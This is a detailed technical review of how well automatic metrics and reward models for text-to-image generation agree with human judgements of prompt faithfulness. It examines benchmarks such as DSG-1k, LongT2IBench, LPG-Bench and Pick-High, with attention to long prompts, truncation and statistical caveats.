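| 1. Is there a motorcycle? | – | no | 0 |
| 2. Are there doors? | – | yes | 1 |
| 3. Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 4. Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 2 | yes | 1 |
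| 5. Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | 1, 2 | yes | 0 |

The picture would score 80% without the dependencies, but it scores 40% with them. The model gave contradictory answers like these for one picture in the paper, answering that there was no car and then that the car was playing soccer.

Taking dependencies into account raised PaLI's agreement with people from 65.2% to 73.8% of questions. On 160 prompts, the total score's rank correlation with people's overall 1-to-5 ratings of text match was 0.57 with or without dependencies, compared with 0.28 for CLIPScore. The dependencies are therefore mainly useful for finding which details are wrong.

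Because some questions depend on others, one missing object in a dense caption can also fail several questions at once. If a picture of the Chevrolet lacks the brick, it fails the questions about the brick's shape and position as well. Those three failures out of 49 questions lower the score by only six points.

The checklist's reliability depends on its questions. Experts checked the questions for 30 of the 160 prompts and found that they covered every fact, but a typical prompt in this set is a single short sentence. Wiles and colleagues report that language models often overlook parts of complex or detailed text when writing questions. In their own checklist metric, Gecko, the language model first marks every word that a picture could confirm or contradict, then writes a question for each.

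### Paragraphs and keyword prompts

Cho and colleagues had PaLI and people answer the questions for all of DSG-1k. The table gives the results by prompt source for Imagen*, another variant of Imagen. The last column shows how often PaLI and people gave the same answer across pictures from three generators.

| Prompt source | Score by PaLI | Score by people | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA160 (assorted) | 95.1 | 88.0 | 87.9% |
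| Paragraphs | 92.1 | 86.2 | 86.4% |
| Lists of relations | 40.6 | 32.8 | 84.9% |
| Scenes that defy common sense | 82.8 | 79.6 | 82.4% |
| Human poses | 89.3 | 73.1 | 69.7% |
| Counting | 72.1 | 47.0 | 66.1% |
| Written text in the image | 86.0 | 56.4 | 60.3% |
| Prompts by real users | 91.1 | 49.4 | 47.6% |

PaLI's scores for paragraphs and for real users' prompts are almost the same, while people's scores for the two differ by 37 points. On the users' prompts, PaLI matched people's answers slightly less often than random guessing would on yes-or-no questions (50%).

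Length can't explain this. According to Wiles and colleagues, the prompts that Cho and colleagues sampled for DSG-1k have at most 200 characters, so the paragraphs are about as short as the users' prompts. The broken grammar of keyword prompts isn't the cause either, since the lists of relations are just as fragmentary ("person has face. person wear shirt"), and PaLI and people nearly always agreed on those because the facts are concrete.

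The difficulty is that users' prompts lead to questions such as whether a cyberpunk city is "highly detailed", whether the art is elegant, or whether the image is "8k". Cho and colleagues found that people disagree on such questions, and that some require knowledge most raters lack, such as what makes a picture look like a Studio Ghibli film. On style questions across all of DSG-1k, Imagen* scored 77.6 when PaLI answered and 17.6 when people did. The score of 49.4 for users' prompts therefore combines real omissions with questions that have no settled answer, which makes it a poor measure of what the pictures leave out.

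Prompt style thus affects how well an automatic score agrees with people even when length stays about the same, and the short keyword prompts are harder to judge. ImageReward and PickScore were trained on such prompts. If people can't agree on whether a picture is "highly detailed" when asked directly, a reward model can't learn much about checking that request from their choices between two pictures. A dense caption contains many more facts to check, but each one is easier to judge.

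The 200-character cap also makes DSG-1k a weak test of truncation. Nearly all of its prompts should fit within CLIP's limit, though some exceed ImageReward's limit of 35 tokens.

PaLI's weaknesses are also a risk when a checklist is used for training, because a generator could learn to exploit the errors of the model that answers the questions. *DreamSync* (2023), which tunes generators on feedback from such models, therefore used one model in training and a different one, PaLI, for its DSG evaluation, along with human raters.

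### Asking people to judge a hundred words

Later in 2024, Google's Imagen 3 team ran a larger evaluation on DOCCI, comparing its new generator with five others on 1,000 of the descriptions (*Imagen 3*, 2024). In pilot tests, raters found it too hard to read more than 100 words and check every detail against two pictures, so the team showed them the original photograph instead of the description. Raters then chose which generated picture was closer to the photograph in content, ignoring style and quality. Imagen 3 won 63% of its comparisons with the second-best generator.

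This makes the task easier but slightly changes what it measures. A photograph contains things that its description leaves out, and a generator can lose points for not including them. Raters probably also give more weight to what stands out in the photograph than to what the text emphasises. The result shows which generator best reconstructs the scene, not which picture the writer of the description would choose.

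The team also compared automatic metrics with human judgements of text match, but on two sets of mostly shorter prompts. One of the metrics was VQAScore, the probability a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text. For 30 pairs of generators, the team tested whether each metric correctly predicted if people would prefer the first, prefer the second or find no clear difference. CLIP was correct for 13 pairs and VQAScore for 24. On the DOCCI descriptions, both VQAScore and people ranked Imagen 3 first. However, VQAScore may favour Imagen 3, because the vision-language model was Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini models had also written captions for Imagen 3's training data.

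Wiles and colleagues provide more direct evidence that long prompts are hard for raters. They drew 1,000 new prompts from the ten sources of DSG-1k without the length cap. Of these, 175 were longer than 200 characters, and the longest had 570. Prompts on which raters agreed most averaged 54 characters, and those on which they disagreed most averaged 173. The high-disagreement group also has more complex scenes and more requests for written text, but it includes a plain paragraph about a snowboarder whose most difficult details are a pine tree, a rock, and the colours of the clothes and the board.

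Raters also agreed less when choosing between two pictures than when judging a picture word by word or question by question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.54 for the choices and from 0.57 to 0.82 for the more detailed judgments. Reward models are usually trained on choices between pictures, so for long prompts their training data may be noisier than detailed judgments would be.

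The choice of task can even change which metric looks better. The table shows results on the 1,000 resampled prompts.

| Metric | Rank correlation with 1–5 ratings | Matches people's choice between two pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| DSG checklist | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| Gecko checklist | 0.58 | 72.2% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 73.1% |

The DSG checklist tracks human ratings much better than CLIP but predicts choices between two pictures slightly worse, probably because a short prompt yields only a few questions and the pictures often get the same score. The Gecko metric avoids many of these ties because it uses the probabilities of the answers instead of a yes or no. It also ran on a newer model, which accounts for part of its lead. Ties should be rarer on DOCCI, where each description yields dozens of questions. CLIP's weak results come from prompts that mostly fit within its input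 limit, which is further evidence that truncation is only part of its problem.

None of these evaluations included ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. In *SELMA*, Li, Cho and colleagues (2024) applied ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, to all 1,060 prompts of DSG-1k. They tuned Stable Diffusion models on the models' own pictures, without using a reward. The checklist score (by 6.9%) and all three reward scores (ImageReward by 0.39 and PickScore by 0.4) rose, and a human evaluation also favoured the tuned models. On average, the rewards moved in the same direction as people's judgements, but these averages are only weak evidence of how well the rewards judge individual pictures or the few paragraph-long prompts in the set.

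## Agreement with people as prompts grow from 30 to 250 words

Two studies from late 2025 directly tested how well ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 agree with people on long prompts. Yang and colleagues built LongT2IBench from prompts of 30 to more than 110 words. *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LPG-Bench, whose 200 prompts average more than 250 words. Both studies found poor agreement on the longest prompts. However, people in both studies judged only how faithfully a picture followed its prompt, not which picture they liked better.

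### Marking every element of a prompt

For LongT2IBench, Yang and colleagues collected 4,500 prompts from DiffusionDB, GPT-4 and DOCCI and kept 3,000, spread evenly over five length bands. These prompts average 82 words, while ImageReward's average 22 by the team's count. Six generators each made one picture per prompt: two common open models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α), two commercial models (DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6) and two Stable Diffusion variants adapted to long text (LongCLIP-SD and LongSD). Of the 18,000 pictures, about 14,000 remained after the team removed unsafe or badly distorted ones and those that annotators couldn't agree on.

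GPT-4 first turned each prompt into a graph of entities, attributes and relations. Trained annotators corrected the graphs, and a further check kept only those that everyone accepted. Annotators then marked each element as matching the picture or not. If an entity was missing, its attributes and relations failed automatically, much as in the DSG checklist. Three more people reviewed the marks, and the majority decided. The alignment score is the share of elements that match:

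alignment score = matching elements / all elements

One 100-word prompt describes a mountain cabin with a fireplace, an armchair and snow outside the window. Two pictures of it match 33 and 57 of 64 elements, for scores of 0.5156 and 0.8906. The lower-scoring picture lacks the woollen blanket and the mug, among other things. The higher-scoring one includes both, but the mug isn't steaming and the snow isn't falling.

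All elements have equal weight because Yang and colleagues wanted to measure progress towards generators that get every detail right. The score therefore measures how complete a picture is, not how much each mistake would bother someone. A missing fireplace counts as one failed element, and so does snow that has already settled, though any attributes and relations that fail with the fireplace are counted separately.

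### Results from 30 words to more than 110

The table shows the rank correlation (SRCC) between these human scores and six existing metrics, none of them retrained on LongT2IBench. Q-Eval-Score is an alignment metric built on a large multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input). The prompts in its dataset average 35 words.

| Metric | 30–50 words | 50–70 | 70–90 | 90–110 | Over 110 | All |
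|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.540 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0.148 | 0.381 |
| PickScore | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.313 | 0.352 | 0.153 | 0.327 |
| ImageReward | 0.283 | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.187 | −0.023 | 0.210 |
| CLIPScore | 0.224 | 0.349 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.269 |
| VQAScore | 0.504 | 0.333 | 0.270 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.298 |
| Q-Eval-Score | 0.470 | 0.460 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.422 | 0.361 |

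HPSv2 has the highest correlation in each of the first four bands, then drops below plain CLIP in the last. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.540 means the metric would order about 69% of random pairs of pictures correctly, and 0.148 means about 55%. ImageReward's −0.023 is effectively zero, and the minus sign isn't meaningful because its linear correlation in the same band is slightly positive, at 0.072.

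The decline is uneven, probably partly by chance. If the test set holds a tenth of the pictures, or about 280 per band, each correlation would have a margin of error of roughly 0.1, and somewhat more because several pictures share a prompt. PickScore's small rise between 70–90 and 90–110 words would be well within that margin, but HPSv2's fall from 0.540 to 0.148 would be far outside it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results above 110 words to the token limits of the smaller models. That explanation fits the last band, where HPSv2 and PickScore lose more than half of their remaining correlation while VQAScore and Q-Eval-Score, which can process longer text, improve. It doesn't fit the first four bands. CLIP's limit is about 60 words, so truncation should start to hurt HPSv2 and PickScore in the second band and get steadily worse. Yet between the first band and the fourth, PickScore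 loses 19% of its correlation and HPSv2 27%, while the two metrics that can process the whole prompt lose more (32% for Q-Eval-Score and 61% for VQAScore).

CLIPScore's results are also hard to explain by truncation. It has the same token limit as PickScore and HPSv2, but its correlation is almost the same at 30–50 words (0.224) as above 110 (0.209). ImageReward's standard limit of 35 tokens, or about 25 words, would cut off prompts in every band, and its correlation barely changes between the first two. Truncation probably contributes to the decline, but something else must also lower the correlations.

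The paper also wrongly lists HPSv2 with VQAScore and Q-Eval-Score as an evaluator based on a multimodal large language model. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP model with CLIP's text limit. Under the paper's grouping, one of the large-model evaluators seems to collapse on long prompts. With HPSv2 grouped correctly, both large-model evaluators score higher than any of the smaller ones on prompts over 110 words, though VQAScore (0.242) is only just ahead of CLIPScore. The best existing metric up to 110 words was therefore a CLIP-based reward model.

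### LPG-Bench and prompts of 250 words

Wang and colleagues selected 200 themes by hand from 500 proposed by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each theme into a prompt of at least 250 words covering the subject, setting, composition, lighting and colours, art style, and mood. People then edited the prompts. Thirteen generators, most of them from 2025, made one picture per prompt.

These prompts are long but less dense in visual detail than DOCCI's captions, because some passages give people little to check against the image. One prompt, about an astronaut tending a garden in an abandoned space station, specifies daisies, tulips and ferns, but it also mentions a suit that hints at many past missions, a sense of introspection, and the hum of machinery, which no picture can show.

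The order of the text also matters more here than in DOCCI, where the opening sentences give the main subject. In the astronaut prompt, the first three sentences describe the station, the suit and the visor. By a rough count, CLIP's length limit cuts off the prompt two words into the fourth sentence, just before the garden is mentioned. A CLIP-based reward model therefore scores the picture against text that omits half of its main content.

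Fifteen trained annotators compared pairs of pictures and chose the picture in each pair that followed the prompt better, or declared a tie. Wang and colleagues removed the ties, which left 12,832 pairs, and measured how often each metric's ranking matched the annotators' choice.

| Metric | What it is | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | preference reward from 2024 | 47.8% |
| CLIPScore | plain CLIP similarity | 48.5% |
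| HPSv2.1 | updated version of HPSv2 | 49.3% |
| PickScore | preference reward | 49.4% |
| ImageReward | preference reward | 50.8% |
| VQAScore | probability of "yes" from a vision-language model | 58.2% |
| LMM4LMM | multimodal model tuned to rate generated pictures | 59.2% |

None of the four preference rewards agrees with people noticeably more often than guessing would. VQAScore and LMM4LMM do, but they still disagree with people on about two pairs in five. VQAScore's 58.2% agreement matches its result on LongT2IBench prompts over 110 words, where a correlation of 0.242 corresponds to about 58% of pairs. The preference rewards do worse here than in LongT2IBench, where HPSv2 and PickScore reached the equivalent of 55%.

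Wang and colleagues also asked multimodal models to rate each picture directly, with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.5%, but most of the open models scored well below 50%, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored only 4.1%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Qwen probably gave both pictures in most pairs the same rating, and the evaluation probably counted ties as errors.

### How far above 50% is better than guessing?

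Wang and colleagues calculated that a metric needs to get more than 50.73% of pairs right to beat chance. If each of the 12,832 pairs is an independent coin toss, the expected number of correct answers is 6,416, with a standard deviation of √(12,832 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 56.6. Adding 1.645 standard deviations, the usual one-sided 95% limit, gives 6,510 correct answers, or 50.73%. ImageReward got 50.83%, just above this threshold.

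The pairs are not independent, however. Thirteen pictures per prompt form 78 pairs, and each picture appears in up to twelve of them, so a metric that overrates one picture can get many pairs wrong at once. A fairer comparison is a metric that gives every picture a random score. For n pictures in a random order, the share of correctly ordered pairs has a standard deviation of

½ √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))),

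which is 10.5 percentage points for n = 13. Averaged over 200 prompts, it falls to 10.5/√200 = 0.74 points, compared with 0.44 points under the assumption of independence. The bar then rises to about 51.2%, and ImageReward no longer clears it.

By the same calculation, MPS is about three standard deviations below 50%, so it seems to give the higher score to the less faithful picture slightly more often than chance would explain. A bias toward some generators' style could cause this, because the same mistake would recur across all 200 prompts. The result would then also depend on which 13 generators were tested.

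The rankings of generators support this possibility for CLIPScore. It ranks Stable Diffusion 3.5 second and the first version of Kolors third, although people ranked these two last. It ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ninth, while people ranked it second. Across all thirteen generators, the rank correlation between CLIPScore and people is −0.16. CLIPScore also ranked a Stable Diffusion model much higher than people did on DOCCI. VQAScore's ranking has a correlation of 0.63 with the human one. Kolors 2.1, which people ranked fourth and VQAScore ranked twelfth, accounts for almost half of the sum of squared rank differences.

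The accuracies are easier to interpret than the rank correlations for individual prompts, which Wang and colleagues advise treating with caution because there are only 13 pictures and many ties. Another reason for caution is that the correlations for CLIPScore and MPS are positive even though both metrics order fewer than half of the pairs correctly, which is hard to reconcile unless the paper gives absolute values.

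### Element by element or side by side

Both teams avoided asking for a single overall score per image. Yang and colleagues consider such scores unreliable for long prompts because annotators have too many details to track. Wang and colleagues found rating scales too subjective and replaced them with comparisons.

Marking individual elements of a prompt makes people check the end as carefully as the beginning, but a formula then sets the weight of each mistake. In a side-by-side comparison, people weigh the mistakes themselves, though they may not check everything. LPG-Bench annotators first looked for the main subjects, the setting and key actions, and quickly ruled out pictures without them. Then they compared positions, logic, style and mood.

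A few details often decided the comparison. One prompt describes a child in an attic leaning over a glowing map on an old trunk, with instructions on light, camera angle and colours. For two pairs of pictures, Wang and colleagues explain the choice by whether the map lies on the trunk and whether the child's bright eyes are visible. LPG-Bench prompts are also more than twice as long as the 100 words that proved to be the limit for raters in the Imagen 3 evaluation.

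Wang and colleagues had 15 annotators vote on each comparison. A picture won if it received at least 10 votes, or if at least eight annotators expressed a preference and at least three-quarters of those favoured it. For example, nine votes to two with four ties was enough, because 9/11 is 82%. Three senior experts decided closer cases, such as seven to six with two ties. The resulting labels should be more reliable than the single choices behind PickScore, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain accuracies near 50%.

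Newer projects combine elements of both approaches. For *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators first scored each picture on its own for text match and three other dimensions, then compared pictures from the same prompt to refine the scores. For HPSv3++, a 2026 successor to HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had annotators pick the best and worst of six pictures on text match alone, and discarded groups in which the annotators saw no difference. These best-worst pairs are easier to judge than LPG-Bench's pairs, some of which have neighbouring ranks.

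### Faithful pictures and preferred pictures

A reward model could fail both tests and still predict which picture people would like better. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses existing test sets to compare how well models understand images and how well they predict preferences. VQAScore averages 79.2% on tests of visual understanding but predicts only 56.8% of human preferences in ImageReward's data. On the same two measures, ImageReward gets 68.5% and 65.1%, and PickScore gets 63.8% and 61.6%. A metric that is better at visual understanding can therefore be worse at predicting preferences, so VQAScore's lead on LPG-Bench doesn't make it the better predictor of overall preference.

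It is less clear how far faithfulness and preference diverge on long prompts. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected 310 prompts averaging about 430 words from Arena, a website where users vote between pictures from different generators. They scored eleven generators with a checklist of about 30 questions per prompt, accounting for dependencies between questions, and compared the results with Arena's public ranking, which reflects overall preference. Recraft V4 placed above Hunyuan Image 3.0 on the checklist (fourth versus tenth) but below it in the public ranking (29th versus 15th).

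In Ban and colleagues' figures, the rank correlation between the public ranking and the faithfulness ranking is about 0.64, which is moderate, though they conclude that the public ranking is a weak proxy for faithfulness. Most of the correlation comes from the top and bottom of the lists, since the same three generators lead both and the same one is last. Among the seven in between, the correlation is −0.39.

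The comparison also mixes prompts of different lengths. Arena's votes cover all kinds of prompts, while the checklist covers only the 310 hardest, so a different preference on long prompts could explain part of the gap. The checklist also relies on a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to answer its questions, though the model agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 1,810 questions in an earlier check. In a random sample of 10,000 Arena prompts, the median length was 393 characters, or around 65 words. This suggests that what people typed into Arena in early 2026 was close in length to the middle bands of LongT2IBench, and not to ImageReward's 22 words.

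A larger reward model may not remove the difference between the two goals. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model from a 27-billion-parameter multimodal model on about five million Arena votes, yet still describes preference rewards as "largely blind" to requirements such as including every requested object. Its evidence comes from tuning generators, which a later section covers, not from testing agreement with people. A short text limit can hardly explain this blindness. A more likely cause is training on votes for overall appeal, which seldom depend on a single missing object.

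### Other reasons for a falling correlation

Correlations can fall even if a metric becomes no worse at reading prompts. One possible cause is a narrower range of human scores. If the relation between metric and human score stays the same but the standard deviation of the human scores shrinks to a fraction u of its earlier value, a correlation r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For HPSv2, halving the spread would lower the correlation from 0.54 to 0.31. The spread would have to shrink to 23% of its original size for the correlation to fall to 0.148.

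Long prompts could reduce the spread of human alignment scores, because a score that averages more elements varies less by chance. A prompt in the last band has perhaps three times as many elements as one in the first. If each element succeeded or failed independently, the spread would shrink to 1/√3, or 58%, and HPSv2's correlation would fall to about 0.35. The real effect should be smaller because elements tend to fail together. For example, when an object is missing, so are its attributes. Average alignment scores also fell as prompts got longer, which leaves more room for scores to differ if most pictures had scored near the top before. A narrower range might therefore explain up to half of HPSv2's decline. Q-Eval-Score's correlation of 0.422 in the last band also shows that human scores there still vary enough for a metric to correlate with them.

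Comparing pictures across prompts is a problem specific to reward models, because preference training doesn't determine how rewards compare between prompts. The LongT2IBench correlations seem to pool all pictures in a length band. Suppose three pictures for one prompt have human scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and rewards of 20, 19 and 18, while three for another prompt have human scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and rewards of 23, 22 and 21. The reward model orders each set perfectly, but in the pooled list every picture is three ranks from its proper place, so Σd² is 54 and the rank correlation is −0.54.

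Pooling could therefore make PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward look worse than they are at choosing between pictures for the same prompt. It would explain a decline in agreement as prompts get longer only if scores also varied more between long prompts than between short ones, which nobody seems to have measured. LPG-Bench avoids the problem by comparing only pictures made for the same prompt, and the reward models do no better there.

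The source of the prompts may also change with their length. Yang and colleagues balanced the number of prompts in each band, but the three sources differ in typical length. Few DiffusionDB prompts are likely to exceed 110 words, while the average DOCCI description does. If the last band contains mostly DOCCI descriptions, the sudden drop there could come from their style and density as much as from their length. That would help explain why agreement with people falls so sharply for HPSv2 and PickScore between 90–110 words and the last band, even though the share of the text they can process changes only gradually. Correlations for each source within each band would show whether the source contributes to the drop, but the published table breaks them down only by band. Wiles and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about metrics from a single subset of the data.

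Part of the failure on LPG-Bench may come from the pictures rather than the prompts, because good generators are harder to tell apart than bad ones. LPG-Bench includes some of the strongest generators of 2025, while the preference reward models were trained on older pictures. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) found in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* that trained reward models also struggle on pictures from newer generators, even for pairs on which experts agree more than 90% of the time.

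But close contests alone can't explain an accuracy of 49%, because LPG-Bench also pairs strong generators with weak ones. For example, it pairs Qwen-Image, which people ranked first, with the original Kolors, which they ranked last. A metric that got the easiest third of the pairs right and did no better than chance on the rest would score 67%. So PickScore and HPSv2.1 must also get many easy pairs wrong.

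### Follow-up work in 2026

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the comparison by length band, with or without newer reward models. The closest is a human evaluation in *MONET* (2026), a large dataset of images with captions written by several models. For 5,000 images, annotators chose which of two captions described the image better. The resulting ranking of the captioning models agreed with similarity scores from two long-text encoders, Long-CLIP and Jina-CLIP-v2, but not with scores from a standard CLIP model, which cut off the longer captions.

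Each comparison uses a single image, so neither the image's attractiveness nor the quality of a generator can affect the result. This makes the test better evidence for the effect of truncation than LongT2IBench or LPG-Bench. But it compares captions for one image, while a reward model has to compare images for one caption. An encoder that reads the whole text could rank the captioning models correctly on average and still miss the one detail that distinguishes two images.

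## Scoring the same request in short and long form

The long prompts in LongT2IBench describe different scenes from the short ones, so length and content change together. A paired experiment avoids this by writing the same request at two lengths. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to expand 800 short prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO, then had six generators make pictures from both versions. On average, all five existing metrics that compare picture and text gave lower scores to the pictures from expanded prompts, while an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt was higher for those pictures. Ba and colleagues call this a scoring paradox and conclude that reward models penalise the rich detail people like.

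### Expanded prompts of at most 50 words

Ba and colleagues fully describe how they expanded prompts for a larger dataset, Pick-High, and seem to have used the same method for the 800 prompts. A small language model first added style phrases to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a fuller description, removed phrases that didn't fit, and merged the rest into at most 50 words. In one example, a seven-word request for an oil painting of a dog doing weights grew to 29 words. The longer version adds "a muscular dog", a gym, Rembrandt lighting, a dramatic angle and 8K resolution. Only the muscles and the gym add to the scene, and the rest are style and quality terms of the kind many DiffusionDB prompts already have.

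These expanded prompts are much shorter than dense captions. Fifty words are about 65 tokens, which is within CLIP's limit but over ImageReward's limit of 35. The experiment therefore tests how rewards change with added detail and polish, and provides little evidence of how reward models handle a paragraph.

The table shows average scores for pictures from the short prompts, then for pictures from the expanded ones.

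| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.689 → 20.395 | 5.884 → 6.169 |
| SDXL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.853 → 21.789 | 6.446 → 6.857 |
| SD3.5-Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 6.555 → 6.780 |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | 0.356 → 0.334 | 1.038 → 0.955 | 21.950 → 21.853 | 6.403 → 6.704 |
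| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 → 0.335 | 0.974 → 0.893 | 21.739 → 21.657 | 6.439 → 6.691 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.021 → 21.899 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

HPSv2 and BLIP's matching score also fell for all six generators, while ICT, a metric that Ba and colleagues designed to tolerate unrequested detail (explained below), rose for five of them. Some of the drops in the existing metrics are tiny. For SD3.5-Turbo, PickScore fell by 0.022 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula gives the picture from the short prompt a 50.5% chance of being preferred. ImageReward's drop of 0.041 corresponds to 51.0%.

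Ba and colleagues give no margins of error. With 800 pairs, a mean difference of 0.022 is more than twice its standard error only if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation below 0.31, and PickScore could easily vary more than that between two pictures. The agreement across generators makes chance a less likely explanation, but all six used the same prompts and expansions, so they aren't six independent tests.

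### Which prompt the scores refer to

Ba and colleagues don't specify in their tables whether the metrics compared the second group of pictures with the short prompts or the expanded ones, but the rest of the paper suggests the short ones. They describe the paradox as arising "for the same prompt", complain of low scores for "complex images paired with simple prompts", and illustrate the problem with a diagram in which the text stays fixed while the picture gains information. Their explanation also works only if the text is short.

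The scores could then fall because the added detail lowers the similarity, as Ba and colleagues believe, or because the generator follows the original request less well when it receives more text. Experts who checked 1,000 items from Pick-High judged that 95% of the pictures met the requirements. If the other 5% caused the entire drop for SD3.5-Turbo, each would have to lose 0.44 points on PickScore or 0.82 on ImageReward. Those losses are possible, so failed pictures might explain the drops in these two preference rewards. They can't explain the entire drop in CLIP, because each would have to lose 0.28 out of an average of 0.34. Pictures from short prompts also fail sometimes, and only the additional failures could lower the scores, so the required loss per picture would be even larger.

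Differences between the generators also support the second explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest and weakest generator, has the largest drop on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and BLIP's matching score, even though Ba and colleagues expect the paradox to appear when generators become good enough to add rich detail. A weak generator is probably more likely to leave out the dog when the prompt also includes lighting instructions.

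Rewriting can damage a simple request. In *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four language models with no special training for the task rewrote prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. All four lowered the counting score of the generator FLUX from 0.75 to between 0.56 and 0.68, and that of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.62 to between 0.49 and 0.53. The rewrites improved the positions of objects, so they were not harmful overall, but a lower reward for images with wrong counts would have been correct.

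### The information argument

Ba and colleagues explain the paradox with information theory. They divide the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t and everything else:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v|t)

They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Unrequested detail increases I(v) in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. When the shared information grows by 10%, the score still falls if the total grows by more than 21%, because 1.1² is 1.21.

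The formula is easier to follow if we count facts instead of bits. The prompt "a cat on a windowsill" states three facts: there is a cat, there is a windowsill, and the cat is on it. Suppose picture A, made from this prompt, shows all three plus the cat's grey fur and a plant, or five facts in total. Picture B, made from an expanded prompt, shows the same three plus six more, or nine in total. A scores 3/√(3 × 5) = 0.77 and B scores 3/√(3 × 9) = 0.58, although both fulfil the whole request.

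The first equation is a standard identity if I(v) and I(v|t) are entropies, which are averages over many pictures and texts. The second is a heuristic. Cosine similarity has the same general form, a product divided by two lengths, but the length of a CLIP vector does not measure how much information a picture contains, and the paper does not derive one from the other. Ba and colleagues also assume that unrequested detail grows faster than shared information in strong generators, but measure neither.

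Part of their reasoning works against the conclusion. They argue that CLIP's training makes the image encoder keep only the information it needs to match pictures with texts. If the encoder discarded the plant, the plant couldn't lower the score. But the encoder probably keeps much of the detail that any one prompt leaves out, because it has to match pictures with many different texts, some of which mention plants.

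A geometric version of the argument is more convincing. If the plant adds a component to the image vector at right angles to the text vector, scaling the image vector back to length one reduces its cosine with the text. This explanation fits plain CLIP. PickScore also gives detailed pictures a bonus, which Liu and colleagues found in the part of the score that ignores the prompt, and this bonus could offset most of the loss. The results for SD3.5-Turbo are consistent with this. CLIP's cosine fell by 0.014, while PickScore's fell by only about 0.0002, assuming the reported PickScore is the cosine multiplied by 100. Training on people's choices may therefore have nearly removed the paradox from PickScore.

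### Do reward models really prefer plainer pictures?

The paper's own preference test contradicts the broader claim that existing rewards give rich pictures low scores. Its data consist of triplets of pictures. Two come from Pick-a-Pic v2, where the user who wrote the prompt chose between them. Ba and colleagues made the third by expanding the prompt and giving it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They made 360,000 such pictures for Pick-High and ranked every one above the other two in its triplet without asking people to compare them.

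The table shows how often each metric agrees with the user's choice, and how often it scores the rich picture above the one the user preferred. ICT and HP are Ba and colleagues' own models.

| Metric | User's preferred picture above the rejected one | Rich picture above the user's preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
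| Aesthetic score | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% |

PickScore scores the rich picture higher three times out of four, and even CLIP does so slightly more than half the time. The order of the older metrics fits what Ban and colleagues write, that PickScore in practice measures aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt, while ImageReward gives more weight to how well the image matches the text.

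These results are compatible with the small drops in the paired experiment, where the same generator made both pictures. Here the rich picture also comes from a newer and better generator than the other two, which could raise the score by more than the unrequested detail lowers it.

People may not always prefer the more detailed picture, either. Ba and colleagues argue that the rising aesthetic score agrees with human preference trends, but that score is higher for the user's preferred picture only 50.9% of the time, which is close to chance. They had people compare pictures from generators tuned on their rewards (a later section covers tuning), but they report no human ratings of the paired pictures from short and expanded prompts. Extra detail can also be a mistake. Someone who types "single green triangle", one of the paper's prompts, presumably doesn't want an ornate background.

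HP scores 100% without any text as input, which is suspicious for a matter of taste. The new pictures must be recognisable from their appearance alone, perhaps because of their sharpness or Stable Diffusion 3.5's typical style. The scores from the paired experiment suggest that the generator matters much more than the expansion. On short prompts, HP gives an average of 0.672 to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.777 to SD3.5-Large-Turbo. Expanding the prompts raises the second figure only to 0.779, and the ICT score falls slightly, from 0.943 to 0.939. Better generators make better pictures, so HP may be measuring real quality, but its perfect accuracy is little evidence that it rewards added detail. A fairer test would use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to make all three pictures.

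Averaged over the three possible comparisons in each triplet, ICT × HP reaches 88.8% and PickScore 79.0%. The entire gain comes from comparisons that include the rich picture. On the users' own choices, ICT × HP is 8.4 points behind PickScore, although its training data also include Pick-a-Pic v2. ICT alone is only 0.4 points above plain CLIP on these choices.

Ma and colleagues account for differences between generators more explicitly in HPSv3++. Their reward model takes the generator's capability as an input, so the model doesn't have to infer that capability from the image.

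### How ICT and HP treat unrequested detail

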